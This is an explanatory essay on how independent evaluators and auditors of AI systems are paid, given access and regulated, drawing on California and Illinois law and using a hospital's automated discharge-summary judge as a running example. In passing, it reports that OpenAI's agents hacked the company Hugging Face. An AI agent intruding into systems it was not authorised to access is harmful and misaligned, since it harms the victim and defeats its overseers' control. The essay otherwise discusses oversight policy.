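A buyer can ask who pays the evaluator, who chooses the tests, what access the evaluator gets, who controls publication, and who is liable if the certificate is wrong.

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep that company satisfied, but refusing fees doesn't fully solve the problem. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond access to their products and free computing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that this access still gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in JPR's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies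 to let them back in.

The choice of tests can change the result without anyone falsifying a number. The hospital's judge catches 400 of 500 faulty drafts, but only 24 of the 60 with a wrong dose. If the company supplied the test drafts and left out those 60, the measured sensitivity would rise from 80% to 85%.

Evaluators need enough time with a model as part of their access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment and then got only four days, NPR reports. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

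A company that controls publication can choose among honest results. A judge that catches 80% of faulty drafts overall will catch at least 85 in a random sample of 100 faulty drafts about 13% of the time. If the company commissioned five such tests and published only the best result, it would have about a 50% chance of being able to advertise a sensitivity of at least 85%.

Liability is the hardest part to arrange. A hospital that relied on the certificate but didn't hire the evaluator may have no contract under which to claim compensation. An evaluator that risks only its reputation has less reason to search thoroughly for faults.

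### When the evaluator also uses an automated judge

Evaluators are as short of experts as hospitals are, so they may use automated judges too. If they do, an evaluator that passes all five tests of independence can still issue a wrong certificate.

Suppose a sample contains 100 faulty drafts, and the evaluator looks for them with its own automated judge instead of having physicians read everything. The evaluator's judge and the hospital's judge each catch 80, but their errors are correlated, so they miss about 14 of the same drafts. The hospital's judge therefore catches about 74 of the 80 faulty drafts that the evaluator's judge finds. Even if physicians remove every false alarm, the evaluator will report a sensitivity of about 92% for a judge that catches 80%. If the errors were independent, the hospital's judge would catch 64 of those 80, and the evaluator would correctly report 80%.

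An evaluator could find errors that its automated judge missed by having physicians read a random sample of the drafts the judge passed. A law or standard for evaluators could therefore require them to validate their automated judges.

### California's two laws

California adopted two laws on AI evaluators on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

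The law doesn't oblige any developer or hospital to use a designated organisation. These organisations must send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods, but they don't have to publish their assessment results. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected that the scheme could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. That is a fair concern about prescribing one test, but requiring evaluators to measure the error rate of whatever test they use would not favour any method.

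According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its certified model injured someone, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who was employed by the company within the past 12 months and had a significant role in the audited work during that time. Auditors must disclose in their reports what they could not examine, and keep the supporting documents for ten years.

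This law comes closest to addressing the problem of automated judges. It requires auditors to describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. But auditors can redact trade secrets, and the requirement doesn't apply to those that make no such claims. A hospital's voluntary test of its judge would probably fall outside the law, because it would measure accuracy rather than compliance with a state requirement.

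### The November recommendations

Both laws may soon change. Nine days after they passed, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to speed up their implementation and to convene experts on further measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under consideration, including placing evaluators in the offices of companies that build the most powerful models.

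The experts' report, published on 18 November, recommends mandatory independent testing and state licences for auditors, which the state could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or expertise. It also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These changes need new legislation, which lawmakers could propose from 7 December.

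The report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. A judge that harms patients one at a time falls outside that definition, however many it harms. The report's coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test for other harms later. The rules on conflicts of interest, for example, would carry over, but auditing a judge of discharge summaries would still require physicians, medical records and a separate reference standard.

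### Illinois requires an audit

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit of companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Cooley notes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that neither California's nor New York's law on such models requires one.

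| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Who pays | Assessed company, regardless of result | Audited company may pay reasonable fees | Developer, regardless of result |
| Who chooses the tests | Evaluator proposes methods when applying to the state | Auditor, following recognised standards where they exist | Auditor, following accepted auditing standards |
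| Access | No right of access | No right of access, but auditor reports gaps | Everything reasonably necessary |
| Who receives the results | Not specified | Audited company | Public, with redactions |
| If the auditor fails | State can end its designation | Removal from register, possible referral to the attorney general | Audit clause names no remedy |
| Automated judges | Evaluator lists its methods | Auditor explains any accuracy claims | Auditor describes its methodology |

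None of the three laws expressly requires auditors to validate their own automated judges. An Illinois auditor could truthfully state that an AI model graded the test results, yet never measure how often that model was wrong.

The Illinois audit also has a narrow purpose. The auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, including compliance with the safety framework the developer wrote for itself, but doesn't have to test the model. The developer publishes the auditor's report and makes any redactions, which it must describe and justify as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

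Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told JPR that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily for show, and thinks strong legal duties can prevent that. Both problems can occur, so what the law requires matters. A hospital required to "audit its judge" could comply with a few interviews, but if it had to report the share of wrong doses the judge catches, it would need to find enough faulty drafts to measure that.

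### Promises without a legal duty

On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The pledge adds outside scrutiny, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. A promise to hire an auditor also does not settle how accurate the auditor's tests have to be.

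Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Embedding evaluators in a company addresses SecureBio's access problem. An evaluator inside the company that sells the hospital's judge could see failed tests, discarded versions and customers' complaints. But embedding can weaken independence in other ways. Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, and the companies did not address that possible conflict in their press releases. Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise staff they work beside.

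Some ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A hospital faces the same difficulty if the few physicians who understand automated judges have advised the companies that sell them. The hospital can ask those physicians to disclose their ties, and it can add a reviewer who has none.

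Evaluators' reports also need a rule for what is made public. In a Financial Express opinion article, a start-up investor proposes that companies may correct factual errors and identify security risks, while an independent reviewer decides what to leave out of the public version. The evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement would stay on record. This is better than letting the company redact the report alone, because the reviewer can remove details that would help an attacker but leave in an embarrassing result.

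### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how fragile that help can be. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. METR also took part in that investigation.

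Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. His post appears in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. All three researchers warned that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking up or working with outside groups.

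OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In the same statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

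The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, and there is only the researchers' word for what it told them. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who don't know exactly what was forbidden may tell evaluators less than they are allowed to. A written list of what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer evaluators' questions. The hospital could require one in its contract with the company that sells the judge.

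### The argument from credit ratings

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks packaged loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the packages. Many packages with the top grade turned out to be far riskier than the grade implied. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), argues that AI certifiers would fail in the same way:

1. Developers choose and pay their certifiers.
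2. A certifier that is stricter or slower than its rivals loses customers.
3. The penalty for a wrong certificate arrives late, and is smaller than the business that strictness would cost.
4. Buyers don't bear the full cost of a failure, so they don't insist on strict certificates.
5. Certifiers will therefore do the minimum that the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can.

The fourth step fits the hospital well, because the hospital would bear some of the cost of failing to catch a wrong dose, but the patient would suffer the injury. The third step is less certain. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. Scholl acknowledges this but replies that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just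 $745,000.

Supporters of licensed verification think the government can correct these incentives. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for verification organisations, proposes that the government set the standards and licensed organisations check whether systems meet them. This would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a related plan in 2023. Governments would decide the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and a regulator that failed could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that competition between regulators would produce better methods than a fixed rulebook from legislators, who lack technical expertise.

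Scholl's best reply is that the rating agencies had government approval too. The risk of losing a licence deters a certifier from issuing bad certificates only if someone discovers them while the licence is still worth keeping. Who is right therefore depends on a few features of the design.

Random re-testing could bring the penalty within months instead of a decade. Suppose a certifier has approved 50 automated judges, including ten it should have rejected. If the state re-tested five at random, it would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The state could also send certifiers a judge whose error rate it already knew, much as the hospital uses sentinel cases. Either check requires the state to have its own expert verdicts, so it can't rely entirely on the certifiers' expertise.

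It also matters who assigns the certifier, because a developer can't move to a more lenient one if the state chooses. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. This goes too far, because certifiers could still compete on accuracy if those that did well in the state's re-tests received a larger share of assignments.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, recommends a pooled fund to pay for the work, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to JPR. METR's disclosure shows why a fund alone wouldn't be enough, since a company could still reward a friendly evaluator with better access. Evaluators would also need a right of access like the one in Illinois.

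A lenient certificate is worth more to a developer when it carries more legal protection. California's earlier draft would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits, and the final law offers much less. But SB 813 still lets companies choose and pay their evaluators and doesn't provide for re-testing, so most of Scholl's objection stands. The November recommendation on assigning auditors would address part of it. Hadfield was one of the four experts behind that report, so the two sides may disagree less than their articles suggest.

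### Certificates that state how thorough they are

Two certificates can show the same sensitivity even if one is based on four days of testing and the other on a year inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI audit standards, has proposed a way to distinguish them. Its January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

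A level indicates how much confidence the audit can support, not how well the product performed. The same judge could pass at the lowest level and fail at the highest because the longer audit found wrong doses that the shorter one missed. Even a long audit can repeat the same measurement error every day if nobody validates the automated judge that the evaluator uses.

AEF-1, the standard behind the recommendation of 20 business days, takes the simpler approach of having evaluators answer a list of questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest. Because SecureBio did this, readers know that its assessment of Astra was short and can rely on it less. Such disclosures are useful and take little effort, but they only describe how the evaluator worked and don't show whether its grading was accurate.

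### A prototype for third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University designed a full procedure for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems. They distinguish assurance from an audit, which usually examines a finished system's results for violations. Assurance also covers how an organisation built and runs the system, and aims to improve it along the way.

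The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. Interviews then cover every stage of the system's life, including why the organisation wanted it, how it collected data and how it monitors results. The assessor also collects data, code and documents. For each topic, the assessor grades both the process and the outcome on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The hospital might score well on process because it chose its judge carefully, but badly on outcome because the judge misses 60% of wrong doses.

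The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor did not get enough access to evaluate the system |
| 2 | Enough access, but the system falls short of basic expectations |
| 3 | The system meets basic expectations, without evidence of best practice |
| 4 | The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards |

The lowest grade is a good idea because an evaluator with too little time can use it to say so, instead of issuing a pass with a warning in the small print.

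An early test of the procedure on two systems provides encouraging but weak evidence. Kim and colleagues report that it was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. One system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, as well as six experts who saw a ten-minute presentation of the procedure.

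The researchers applied the procedure themselves and wrote the grading scale using what they learned from the first system. They interviewed nobody from the communities that either system affected, although their method calls for such interviews. They describe the evidence as exploratory and note that a real test of effectiveness would require following organisations for years and comparing those that used the procedure with those that didn't.

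People do the grading here, so the equivalent of validating an automated judge would be to have two assessors grade the same system separately and compare their results. No step in the procedure requires this, so a hospital that received a grade of 3 would not know whether another assessor would have given it a 2.

### How uncertainty affects a pass

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass to document its decision rule, meaning how it took measurement uncertainty into account. The laboratory must also consider the risk of passing something that should have failed or failing something that should have passed.

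Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 75%, and the evaluator tests the judge on 100 faulty drafts. The evaluator could pass any judge that catches 75 or more. Or it could pass only those that catch 83 or more, because a judge with a true sensitivity of 75% would catch that many less than 5% of the time.

| True sensitivity of the judge | Chance of passing with a limit of 75 | Chance of passing with a limit of 83 |
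|---|---|---|
| 70%, should fail | 16% | 0.2% |
| 80%, should pass | 91% | 27% |

Both rules are defensible, but a pass means something different under each. Under the lenient rule, about one in six judges whose sensitivity is 70% will pass. Under the strict rule, most judges whose sensitivity is 80% will fail, including the hospital's, unless the evaluator tests more drafts. A buyer who sees only "pass" can't tell which risk the evaluator took.

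The strict rule would not catch an error in the evaluator's own judge. If shared blind spots made a sensitivity of 80% look like 92%, the hospital's judge would clear the limit of 83 easily. ISO/IEC 17025 addresses this in general terms by requiring laboratories to validate the methods they develop. An automated judge that an evaluator built to grade test results would reasonably count as such a method.

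Neither California nor Illinois requires AI evaluators to meet that standard. AB 1405 mentions ISO only as one possible source of the standards an auditor applies. The hospital can still ask for the same information in its contract. It would need the decision rule and the number of faulty drafts in the test. If the evaluator used an automated judge, the hospital would also need that judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured by physicians who read the drafts without seeing its verdicts.
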